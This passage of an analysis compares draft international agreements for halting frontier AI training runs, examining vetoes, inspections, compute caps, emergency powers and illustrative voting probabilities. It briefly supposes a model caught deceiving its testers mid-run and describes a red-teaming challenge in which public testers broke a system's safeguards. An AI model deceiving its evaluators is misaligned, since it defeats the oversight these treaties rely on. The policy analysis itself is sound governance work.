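The cap has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a research field with years of success in aligning AI, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. The articles include none of these conditions. Both governments would have to decide to lift the cap, so either could keep it in place for as long as the agreement lasted.

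### Two signatures before a run begins

The strongest brake in the agreement is in Article IV, paragraph 2(b). As in September, a government must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. The November agreement also requires an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the data centre, to approve the run in writing. Either inspector may refuse or require changes first.

If the two inspectors disagree, nothing starts, as under the permission systems that ControlAI and PauseAI propose.

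The rule applies in every member state. For example, a group of Brazilian hospitals training a medical model with 3 × 10²² FLOP would need signatures from both the US and Chinese inspectors. The CTB may create exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other activities the Director-General considers safe, but the text is unclear on whether an exempted run would still need both signatures.

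The draft also doesn't require an inspector to give reasons or decide by a deadline, and it provides no appeal. China could refuse every American run simply to hold back a competitor. The United States could then do the same to China, and the fear of retaliation might keep both reasonable. If it didn't, all training above 10²² FLOP would stop. People who share MIRI's view of the danger could accept that outcome more easily than those who want new medical models.

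The inspectors would also see the code and data behind every medium-sized run in the world. They may not take storage devices or data out of the building, but they could still remember ideas they saw there. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

### Stopping a run that has begun

Under paragraph 2(e), the CTB can pause an approved run or a whole class of runs, with no time limit, on the same grounds as the September agency.

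However, Article III gives each Council member a veto over the CTB's decisions. A pause order is a decision, so the government whose company is doing the training can apparently cancel it. The accompanying notes support this broad reading of the veto, since they allow the CTB to act quickly but let any Council member veto its decisions. Another sentence in Article III mentions only the CTB's "recommendations", which could support a narrower veto. On the broader reading, an order would take effect at once and last until a Council member vetoed it, perhaps only hours later.

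Inspectors might be able to avoid this problem because either one may require changes to a run at the start. The American inspector could presumably agree to a Chinese run only on condition that it stopped a tenth of the way through and waited for two new signatures. If the inspectors disagreed at that point, the run would stay stopped. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and China might argue that a demand for repeated approval goes beyond a modification.

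A pause order also covers only training. It would not apply to a finished model that caused trouble in use or during a test, as the models in the Hugging Face attack did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments will need more invasive controls than those proposed if a model is dangerous simply to run. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. The case for leaving the use of existing models alone depends on that judgement still being true when governments sign.

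Paragraph 2(g) keeps the September rule that a government must halt any forbidden run it discovers, and that the run may resume only with the agency's approval. The wording seems to put the duty on whichever government discovers the run, even if the run is abroad, but normally only the government with authority over the site could carry it out. Here a veto helps keep the run stopped, since China could apparently block a CTB decision to let an American company resume. The rule's weakness is that it has no effect unless the responsible government admits that the run exists and is over the limit.

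The Director-General can also act against many runs at once, because he or she keeps the emergency power under Article III, paragraph 4(d), to change the limits immediately. The change now lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

MIRI's descriptions of this power differ slightly. In a later summary, MIRI says it expects an emergency change to last up to 30 days before it needs approval. In a post published a week after the draft, MIRI described the change as effective for 30 days "unless the Council objects". The first description suggests a guaranteed month to examine the danger. The second could mean that an objection ends the change on the first day, and if each member's general veto applies, one government's objection would be enough. The treaty text fits the first description better, because it mentions the veto only for what happens after 30 days. A negotiator who wants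 the guaranteed month should insist that the treaty state it explicitly.

### Switching off the chips

As in September, Article VII requires owners to power off AI hardware if the CTB cannot rule out forbidden training on it. The article also allows for on-chip controls that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Until such controls are available, someone has to shut the hardware down on site. Scher and colleagues think that controls robust enough for this setting would take two to five years to develop, though fitting them to existing chips might take only one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

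The Council decides whether to switch off American chips remotely, so the United States would have to consent. The CTB decides whether a site is unverifiable, and the United States could apparently veto that decision too. Article VII also lets the CTB give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues include this provision partly to make the agreement acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies. But inspectors would then have the least access to the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

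### Inspections and disputes

Inspectors work permanently at declared data centres, so challenge inspections are mainly for undeclared ones. Article X keeps the September procedure, including the 24-hour deadline for the host to grant access and the limit of 20 inspections a year in each country, but both Council members must now agree to each inspection.

The United States and China can therefore each block any inspection on their own territory. The 24 hours begin only when the Council calls for the inspection, and the Council has no deadline for deciding whether to do so.

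Article XI sets a faster pace for disputes. A government that suspects a violation notifies the other, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaint goes to the Council, which has the same remedies as in September. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before attacking. But by their figures, a secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. The deadlines also apply only to the accused government, so the Council can take as long as it likes to rule.

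A finding of violation also appears to need both votes. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but does not define the word, so one could argue that judging a complaint is reactive and falls outside the rule. Even then, a majority vote would require both members, because the Council has only two.

### When the two governments disagree

The table below shows what would happen to each decision if one government wanted a halt and the other did not. The text explicitly states the outcomes for starting a run, extending an emergency change and approving an inspection. The other outcomes are inferred from the veto and the consensus rule.

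| Decision | Who takes it | Result of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | One inspector from each country | The run does not start |
| Resume a forbidden run after a halt | CTB | The run stays stopped |
| Extend an emergency limit beyond 30 days | Council | The old limit returns |
| Pause an approved run | CTB | The run continues |
| Power off chips that nobody can verify | CTB | The chips stay on |
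| Inspect a suspected secret site | Council | No inspection |
| Find that a government broke the agreement | Council | No finding and no penalty |

The agreement is strict about which training runs may start but lenient about almost everything afterwards. Suppose both inspectors approve a Chinese run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, but halfway through, the CTB finds that the model is deceiving its testers and orders a pause, which China vetoes. The United States can complain, and will receive an explanation within five days, or take the matter to the Council, where China has a vote. It could also put real pressure on China by refusing to sign for any other Chinese run until China gives way, but this might take weeks to work, and the run might finish first. The only check left after that is Article XII, which allows sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

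Even Article XII may not apply, because it covers activities aimed at superintelligence that violate certain other articles. The Chinese run was below the cap and had both signatures, and China had no duty to pause it if the veto was valid. The United States would have to rely on Article I, which forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. China would reply that the American inspector had approved the run.

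A serious argument for the vetoes is that neither government is likely to sign an agreement that lets others order it to stop, and a council majority could not physically force a nuclear power to obey. Using a veto also gives the other country information. If China accuses the United States of hiding a data centre and the United States blocks the inspection, China will have more reason to believe the accusation.

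The draft also gives both governments good ways to gather evidence. The CTB must pass them all its information unfiltered. Article X protects national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing) and forbids governments to hide activities from them. It also has member states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Each government might therefore know quite a lot about the other's violations but be unable to obtain an official finding.

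But this defence does not explain why a government can use its veto to block a run before it starts, but to block a pause once the run is under way. Each government already accepts that its rival can prevent a run from starting, so it would give up little more by accepting that a paused run stays paused until both agree to resume. A single sentence exempting pause orders from the veto would make this change, and its omission may be an oversight.

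Inspections could have a similar rule. Barring the accused government from voting would not help much, because the accuser would then decide alone, so the agreement could simply let each power inspect the other on request. The limit of 20 inspections a year would then prevent either side from using them to harass the other, a protection the two powers hardly need under the present text.

Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that they left out of the articles: mutual killswitches, chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence, and moving important data centres to third countries that could seize them. They present these as ways to discourage withdrawal, but any of them could also let each power stop the other's training without an attack.

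### Protective Actions

As in the September version, Article XII lets any member state take Protective Actions on its own, up to and including a military attack. The state must first try measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency.

As safeguards, the article requires the state's public statement to name its targets and set out the conditions for ending the action. The state may not annex territory or use the action to change another country's government. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant chips, or when the attacking state decides that the threat is over.

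The Executive Council's later review could restrain most countries, since the United States and China could jointly condemn an attack by a smaller state. It would not restrain the United States or China, which have the greatest capacity to attack a data centre, because a finding against either would need that country's own vote. The United States might also be able to block the certificate that would end its own operation.

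One objection is that writing this permission into an agreement makes a war between nuclear powers more likely. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force to stop weapons programmes, whatever a treaty allows, and that explicit rules let governments know in advance what would provoke an attack and can limit when and how they attack. This seems right for a small state with one illegal data centre, but it is much less reassuring for a dispute between the United States and China. Under the article, governments promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, but the government under attack would decide for itself whether the attack was measured.

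MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. These alliances show that bitter rivals can cooperate when they fear something else more. The paper argues that deterrence will not be enough, because some companies and governments want superintelligence so badly that threats will not stop them. The coalition must therefore make it impossible for them to build it.

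But those allies were fighting a third party. In MIRI's agreement, one of the most likely violators is the other founding member, which holds many of the world's AI chips and has the expertise to use them. The post concedes that critics could reasonably call the threat unclear, not external, or not something a coalition can defeat. Its position is also in some tension with the notes to Article XII, where Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as central to the agreement. The two positions are compatible if deterrence is for cautious governments and force is for all others, but the articles do not explain how to tell which kind a government is.

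### Countries without a vote

Under the agreement, all other states would give up large training runs and accept inspections, while the United States and China could change the rules. The Council may invite selected countries to join its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they cannot vote.

Scher and colleagues reply that they do not want to settle the Council's membership in advance. They expect powerful countries, and those with special leverage over AI, to negotiate for a seat before joining the agreement. The Netherlands would have a strong case because ASML is Dutch. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so a seat is hard to imagine. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

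MIRI's post on states outside the agreement proposes other benefits for countries with less leverage in return for joining. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful applications, and richer members would share the costs of monitoring with poorer ones. States that stayed out would be unable to buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Members could also ban imports of these states' AI services.

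This would probably work on countries that depend on imported chips, but it does not answer the complaint about fairness. A government that joined mainly to avoid punishment might also be less eager to look for hidden chips on its own territory. MIRI warns that if only some countries take part, the cautious ones will slow down while the reckless ones race ahead.

In a rival proposal on LessWrong, eva b argues that most middle powers, which have no vote under MIRI's agreement, have an interest in preventing anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. They would form a coalition and use export controls and import restrictions to press other countries to join a verification system, for which eva b suggests using MIRI's Articles IV to IX. Those articles would need editing first, because Article IV as written would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve the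 middle powers' training runs even if neither superpower had joined.

### Watching researchers

The agreement provides for monitoring people as well as chips, because a few researchers with a better training method could undermine the cap. Article IX allows the United States and China to interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or work on related ones. It also allows monitoring of their employment and lets auditors from both countries work inside high-risk organisations. Each government must punish forbidden research severely enough to deter it. The paper estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, although some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

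A government could easily turn such a system against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian abuse is possible but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that democracies already restrict nuclear research and inspect sensitive industries, and that narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency could limit abuse.

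MIRI also argues that monitoring a few thousand researchers now could avoid the need to monitor everyone else later. If methods kept improving threefold each year, the size at which governments had to start monitoring groups of chips would have to fall just as fast. Starting from 16 H100s, this limit would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers. MIRI doubts that this is possible and considers it morally undesirable in any case.

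That is a good argument for restricting some research, but it does not show that these powers are safe. The articles protect confidential information and whistleblowers, and a researcher's home state may supervise an interview to prevent misconduct. They do not give a researcher the right to a lawyer, a court or an appeal against a decision that a project is forbidden. Those protections would have to come from national law, which is weakest in the countries where abuse is most likely. When it announced the draft, MIRI promised to examine the threat of authoritarianism in a later post. By September 2026 its blog had several new posts on verifying chip use, but none devoted to that question.

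## Who can trigger a halt and by what vote: the drafts compared

MIRI's two drafts use almost the same words to let an agency pause a training run, but the vetoes in the November text make that power much weaker. A comparison therefore has to cover the voting rules as well as the halt clauses.

The table below compares the main drafts on the same questions. It begins with the treaty Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), and ends with a proposal for how a cap on training should end, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). "Not stated" means that the text gives no answer, and "inferred" means that the text implies the answer but does not state it. The ControlAI row is based on the summary of *A Narrow Path* and the group's briefs for lawmakers.

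| Draft | Who orders the halt | Vote | Evidence required | Duration | Who can block it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | Each government, on its own territory (inferred) | Not stated | A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap, or other dangerous development | Not stated | The government concerned (inferred) | For the cap, a future agency with "compelling evidence" of safety |
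| MAGIC plan, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Signs of dangerous capabilities | Until the laboratory proves its models safe | Not stated | Not stated |
| PauseAI, 2024 | A world agency, by withholding approval | Not stated | None; the largest models need a guarantee of safety | Until the agency approves | Not stated | The agency |
| ControlAI, 2024 | A national regulator, by refusing a licence | Not stated | An inadequate plan for reducing risk (inferred) | For the wider ban, at least 20 years | Each government, for its own companies (inferred) | Not stated |
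| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Safety institutes find the danger and governments pause the run | Not stated | Tests that show an unacceptable risk | Not stated | A government that refuses to act (inferred) | The institutes (inferred) |
| MIRI, September 2025 | The agency pauses runs; its head can lower the limits | Pause: none (inferred). Limits: council majority after 30 days | Pause: worrying capabilities or behaviour. Limits: a security risk | Pause: open-ended. Limits: 30 days unless renewed | Pause: not stated. Limits: half the votes cast | Pause: the agency. Limits: they lapse without a vote |
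| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Either inspector before a run, the agency during it; its head can lower the limits | Pause: none (inferred). Limits: both governments after 30 days | As in September; an inspector needs no stated reason | As in September | The United States or China (partly inferred) | Pause: the agency, unless vetoed (inferred). Limits: they lapse without a vote |
| Finke, 2026 | Nobody; the cap applies from the start | None | Training above the cap | 5 years, or 7 if the parties agree | Not stated, but any party can leave at 4 months' notice | The parties together |

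The voting column has the most gaps. Only the two MIRI drafts contain a voting rule for an emergency measure, and neither has an explicit voting rule for the pause order.

General treaty law fills some of the other gaps. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty ends either as its own text provides or with the consent of all the parties. If a treaty capped training and had no clause on how the cap could end, any one party could keep the cap in force by withholding consent. The Convention does not settle whether a single paused training run can resume, because the treaty would stay in force either way.

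### A cap with an end date

No full treaty text with a new halt clause seems to have appeared in 2026. Finke's workshop paper is an outline rather than a treaty, and it covers how to end a halt, which earlier drafters mostly left for later. It assumes that China and the NATO members have already agreed to a training cap like the one in the November agreement, while some less capable countries have not joined.

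The cap would last five years. During that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke does not explain what happens if the parties also disagree about the extension. The agreement is supposed to end after five years, so it would presumably expire, and developers could train models of any size again. NATO has 32 members, so 33 governments might have to agree. If each had an independent 95% chance of supporting an extension, the chance that all of them would support it is only 18%. Finke mentions a variation that requires only selected signatories to consent, which would make an accidental expiry less likely.

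The paper also acknowledges that developers who expected the cap to expire could spend its last year preparing for much larger runs, and that lobbyists would know exactly when to press for its end. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. According to Finke, the main advantages of a fixed term are that it is feasible, earlier treaties have used one, and nobody can dispute when it has ended.

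Finke also expects governments to want a way out before the term ends, because their views of AI may change quickly. A government that sees no lawful exit is more likely to break the agreement, and in Finke's scenario the other parties have no technical means of switching off its chips, so the proposal includes a withdrawal clause. The notice period is four months, compared with six in Miotti's treaty and twelve in both MIRI drafts. Finke bases it on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of such a site so far took about four months, so the signatories would need to be free of the cap by then to stay ahead. But the clause would let any signatory that could point to extraordinary events end the halt on its own territory with only four months' notice. Finke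 would drop the clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026). That month, Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* described a British bill by Alex Sobel MP that would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to promote an international ban. Miotti wants the United States to begin with bilateral agreements. These appeals and national bills do not settle who could order a halt abroad. A bilateral agreement would also start with the voting problem of the November draft, since each government would probably insist on a veto.

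### Deciding before an emergency or during it

A compute cap lets governments settle the hardest vote in advance. When they negotiate a figure such as 10²⁴ FLOP, they don't know which training run will turn out to be dangerous, so they bargain over a general rule. In an emergency vote, everyone knows whose company would have to stop, and that company's government has an obvious reason to find the evidence weak.

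The disadvantage is that new research can make a fixed cap too high without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After another invention of that size, a run at the cap could achieve what previously took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without breaking any limit on computation. Somebody would then have to lower the cap quickly, which is itself an emergency decision.

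A cap therefore needs monitoring. Under Article XIII of the November agreement, the CTB may require tests of models trained within the limits and use the results to judge whether the limits are still low enough. Some changes would escape both a cap and a pause order. Scher and colleagues give the example of a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better on a critical test. An order to stop training would not prevent this, because the method involves no training.

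Most of the drafts divide the decision between experts and governments, but at different points. Under both MIRI drafts, an official can lower the limits at once, and governments decide a month later whether the change lasts. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the institutes make the finding and governments act on it. Finke would have experts propose how to end the halt and governments accept or reject the proposal.

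Finke gives two reasons why governments may not want to leave the whole decision to an expert council. They may weigh the risks differently from the experts, for example by worrying more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, and they may be more or less cautious.

Governments could leave less room for disagreement by asking the council only whether a system resists attempts to make it produce harmful output, but the answer may still depend on who does the testing. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers with a strong incentive to succeed spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and no single tester obtained harmful output in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A council that met after the closed trial could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the system resisted such attacks.

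An expert who can order a halt also needs protection from the government that the halt disadvantages. The consensus rule in the November agreement provides a little. The Executive Council appears to need both votes to recall the Director-General, so the United States could not on its own dismiss the official whose agency had paused an American training run, though in practice it would not need to because it could veto the pause.

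### What a deadlock leaves in place

If a council has *n* members and a decision needs *k* votes, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it by voting no. That is one member in a council of two that needs both votes, and eight in a council of fifteen that needs eight votes. These members can keep training going if stopping it requires a vote, or keep it stopped if resuming it requires one.

A consensus rule can therefore be strict or lenient. Under the November agreement, a disagreement prevents a new run from starting but lets an emergency limit lapse after 30 days. Under Finke's proposal, a disagreement would leave the cap in place for the first five years but would probably remove it at the end of the fifth.

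People who think that one missed danger could kill everyone will want a treaty to require a vote to continue training rather than to halt it. Scher and colleagues defend consensus partly because it helps the limits survive short-term pressure to relax them. They also acknowledge that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little or no benefit. Another risk is that a government able to keep a halt going by itself might let a harmless run resume only in return for an unrelated concession, such as lower tariffs.

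Majority voting makes this harder, because the others can usually find a different eighth vote. It also means a country may have to obey an order it opposed, a problem several drafters try to address by turning to the United Nations.

### The Security Council's five vetoes

Miotti's treaty has governments report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the Security Council among the steps a government should normally try before using force. The great advantage of going to the Council is that its binding decisions apply to every UN member, including those that have not joined the AI treaty.

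The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent, including the United States and China. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. This rule would apply to ordering a country to stop a training run, imposing sanctions on it or authorising force against it. A permanent member can veto an order to stop its own training run, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement.

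The United States and China, the countries most likely to be training the most advanced models, could each veto Security Council enforcement against themselves. Any of the five permanent members could also use its veto to protect an ally, or a foreign data centre that its own companies use.

Scher and colleagues note that the UN Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions on Iran, and sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. A similar order might work against a smaller country with a secret data centre, but North Korea's defiance shows that agreement among the Council's five permanent members does not guarantee a halt.

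The veto also affects how a halt ends. If the Security Council ordered a country to stop training and set no end date, it would need a new decision to lift the order, and any permanent member could veto that too. China, for example, could keep a halt on a Brazilian laboratory in force after the other fourteen members had concluded that the danger was over. If the order instead expired after six months, any permanent member could veto its renewal. The AI drafts that refer cases to the Security Council do not specify whether the order should have an end date.

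The September treaty gives the same five countries permanent seats on its own council but no vetoes. In its commentary, MIRI compares them to the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised, and argues that without those powers as central partners, that treaty would probably have failed from the start. This is a good reason to include the five countries, but they might well demand a veto as a condition of joining, and the comparison gives no reason to expect them to accept less.

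### An illustrative vote

A simple calculation with invented probabilities shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose that each member of a council has a 90% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of seeing danger in a safe run, and that members judge independently and vote accordingly. The last column assumes instead that the "accused", the state whose company is doing the training, votes against a halt whatever the evidence.

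| Rule for ordering a halt | Dangerous run stopped | Safe run stopped | Dangerous run stopped if the accused always votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members of a council of two | 81% | 1% | 0% |
| Either member of a council of two | 99% | 19% | 90% |
| Eight members of fifteen | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% |
| Security Council: nine of fifteen, including all five permanent members | 59% | Almost 0% | 0% if the accused is a permanent member |

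In the first two rows, both members recognise a danger with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both raise a false alarm with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If either can act alone, a dangerous run continues only when both miss the danger, which happens 1% of the time. A safe run continues only when both clear it, so 81% of safe runs continue and 19% stop. In a council of fifteen, a wrong decision requires at least eight members to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about one in 30,000. The Security Council does worse because one mistaken permanent member can block it (the calculation ignores abstentions).

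The accused state's vote makes the largest difference. It reduces the two-member council's chance of stopping the dangerous run from 81% to zero. The fifteen-member council's chance falls only from 99.997% to 99.98%, because it needs just eight of its other fourteen members.

Whether a 19% rate of false halts is too high depends on how common dangerous runs are. If one run in a hundred were dangerous, only 5% of halts would be justified when either member could order one, and governments might soon stop taking them seriously. Under two-member consensus, 45% would be justified. Changing from consensus to a halt by either member raises the chance of stopping a dangerous run and the chance of stopping a safe one by 18 percentage points each. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, the change is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous run is more than 99 times as bad as stopping a safe one. MIRI,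 which thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, would readily accept that ratio, but a government that expects serious but limited accidents might not.

A two-member council could also keep its consensus rule but vote on lifting a pause instead of ordering one. Suppose an agency as reliable as each government orders the pause, which stands until both governments agree to lift it, and the accused state always votes to lift it. A dangerous run then stays stopped if the agency and the other government both recognise the danger, which happens 81% of the time. Only 1% of safe runs stay stopped. If the accused state can veto the pause, as it apparently can under the November agreement, both figures are zero.

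### Why real votes would be less reliable

The fifteen-member council does so well because its members judge independently, which real governments would not do. Most of them have no means of testing an advanced model and would rely on the same agency's report. Governments that vote later may also copy those that vote first. In the extreme case, where every member follows a report that is right 90% of the time, the council would catch 90% of dangers and stop 10% of safe runs, whether the rule required one vote, eight or all fifteen.

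The result would be worse if every government were likely to miss the danger. If each had only a 40% chance of recognising it, perhaps because the evidence was highly technical, a rule requiring eight votes out of fifteen would stop a dangerous run only 21% of the time. A large council improves on its members' judgement only if most of them are more likely to be right than wrong. This is an argument for letting a small expert agency order the first pause, even where a larger council decides how long it lasts.

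Governments also vote according to their interests. Some may side with the accused state because they depend on it for military protection, trade or access to its AI models. If six allies always do so, all eight remaining members must recognise the danger to order a halt, which happens only 43% of the time under the original probabilities. With a seventh ally, the council can never order a halt. Eight rivals could also order a false halt, stopping a safe run merely to slow a competitor.

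### Winning a vote against a great power

If the September council voted eight to seven to stop a run in the United States and the US government refused, the run would go on. The United States would control the data centre, its electricity supply and its owner, and the agency has no police force. The other countries could impose sanctions, stop selling equipment to American chipmakers or attack the site. Sanctions would also hurt the countries that imposed them and might work too slowly, and few governments would bomb a nuclear power to enforce such a narrow vote.

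The founders of the UN gave the great powers a veto partly so that the Security Council would not order measures it could enforce only through a war between its strongest members. The two-member council in the November agreement has a similar rationale, since Scher and colleagues want decision-making power to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". A veto spares the council the embarrassment of issuing an order that nobody obeys, but the dangerous training run continues whether the order is vetoed or ignored.

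A majority decision could still have some effect. Finke assumes that great powers would have few material reasons to comply and that a violation would mainly harm their reputation. A finding by an independent council would add to that harm and give investors, employees and friendly governments a reason to put pressure on the company. A two-member council that cannot agree produces no finding. It is hard to predict how much this pressure would achieve. Finke thinks reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with everyone else, but is unsure whether they will.

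Finke mentions a more favourable scenario in which the parties could switch off one another's chips, as with MIRI's mutual killswitches. If the council controlled the switches instead, it could stop an American run without sanctions or an attack. But the United States would have to install them first, and would probably want a veto over their use before doing so.

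## Confirming that training has stopped, and how fast a halt must come

A vote to halt a training run, even a unanimous one, must take effect before the run finishes. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the size above which both MIRI drafts require supervision, and two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and do useful work at half their peak speed.

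An H100 can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Half of the 8-bit figure is again 9.9 × 10¹⁴, so for 16 chips:

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ = 1.584 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.1 million seconds ≈ 2 years

On the same assumptions, 100,000 chips perform 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 10,100 seconds, or 2.8 hours. Both MIRI drafts give a government 24 hours to admit inspectors. By then the cluster would have performed 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eight times the cap. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the 16 chips would need about five years to reach the cap, but the 100,000 chips would still reach it in about seven hours, before the inspectors had to be admitted.

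Dividing 11,700 by the number of chips in a cluster gives the number of days it takes to reach the cap. A 24-hour deadline is short enough only for clusters of fewer than about 11,700 chips. The November agreement gives an accused government five days to explain itself, which is short enough only for clusters of fewer than about 2,300 chips.

A run that passes the cap has not necessarily produced a dangerous model, because Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect danger. The same 100,000 chips would need nearly 12 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors who arrive after a day might therefore still prevent the harm the treaty is meant to stop. But nobody knows how large the safety margin is, and it shrinks as training methods improve.

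### Approval before a run and orders during it

A rule that requires approval before training starts avoids this race, because the developer must wait for the authority, however long it takes. Once the run has begun, an emergency order may have very little time to work. On 100,000 chips, even a permitted run just below the cap would last less than three hours. In that time, someone would have to notice a worrying behaviour, convince the person who can order a pause and get the order to the data centre. A check after each tenth of the run would mean stopping every 17 minutes.

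A simple remedy is to slow permitted runs. The November agreement lets the American and Chinese inspectors require changes before they sign, so they could presumably insist on fewer chips. On 1,000 chips, a run to the cap would take 11.7 days, and each tenth of the run would take 28 hours. The developer would get its model later, but could use its remaining chips to serve customers. Neither MIRI draft mentions this option.

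Chip licences like those Al Ramiah and colleagues describe would also help if they allowed a fixed number of operations rather than a fixed period. 100,000 chips would pass the cap long before a daily licence expired, whereas a licence for 10²³ operations would stop them at that number, however fast they ran.

Large declared data centres also need continuous monitoring, because an operator could switch thousands of chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model. Inspectors already in the building might notice within minutes, but the November text does not let them stop a run themselves. They would have to report to the CTB and wait for an order. A drafter could let them cut the power first and have the CTB review the decision afterwards.

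Emergency powers are more useful against runs that have not started. If the Director-General lowers the cap after one alarming result, it doesn't matter much whether the order takes an hour or a day to reach developers still preparing similar runs.

### A whistleblower's report, draft by draft

Suppose a technician reports that 10,000 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site in a member state have just begun a training run. At the speed above, the run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. The table shows what could happen next under each draft.

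| Draft | Who can act | Vote needed | Earliest halt under the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | The host government | None | No time can be derived; governments must be able to halt runs "swiftly" |
| MAGIC plan, 2023 | The host government, through cloud providers | Not stated | No time can be derived |
| PauseAI, 2024 | The world agency (inferred) | Not stated | No time can be derived |
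| ControlAI, 2024 | The national regulator (inferred) | Not stated | No time can be derived |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | The host government, after safety institutes have tested the model | Number of institutes not stated | No time can be derived; the tests come first |
| MIRI, September 2025 | The host government, or the agency by ordering the chips off | None for a halt (inferred); a council majority for an inspection | At once if the host or the owner complies; otherwise inspectors get in within 24 hours of the council's call |
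| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | As in September | None for a halt, but the United States or China can veto the agency's order (inferred); both must approve an inspection | As in September |
| Finke, 2026 | Each government, under the cap (inferred) | Not stated | No time can be derived |

A halt could still come quickly under the drafts without a deadline, because a willing government could send police to the site within an hour. The deadlines matter when the host government hesitates or is running the project itself.

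Under the November agreement, the technician can report to the CTB anonymously, and a non-disclosure agreement cannot lawfully prevent this. The United States and China would both see the report. The host government's duty to halt the run probably applies almost from the start, because after 17 minutes the run passes 10²² FLOP, the size above which it needed approval.

If the host government is unwilling, any other state can request an inspection directly, without waiting five days for an explanation. The Executive Council has no deadline for agreeing to the request, but if it agreed within an hour, the host would have to admit the inspectors by hour 25, three hours before the run reached the cap. If the run used 100,000 chips instead of 10,000, the inspectors could arrive 22 hours after it reached the cap. Article X also gives them no explicit power to switch anything off.

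Article VII's rule on switching off unverifiable chips may offer a faster route, because the CTB cannot verify anything at a site it has never seen. The CTB could arguably order the chips switched off based on the technician's report, although the host might object that the article mainly concerns declared data centres. The September treaty has the same rule without a veto, which makes it the fastest draft on paper, but a halt would still depend on the owner obeying.

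A single government could also take Protective Actions without waiting for a vote, but one anonymous report would be weak justification for a military attack. Governments would probably spend the first hours looking for confirmation from satellites or their own agents.

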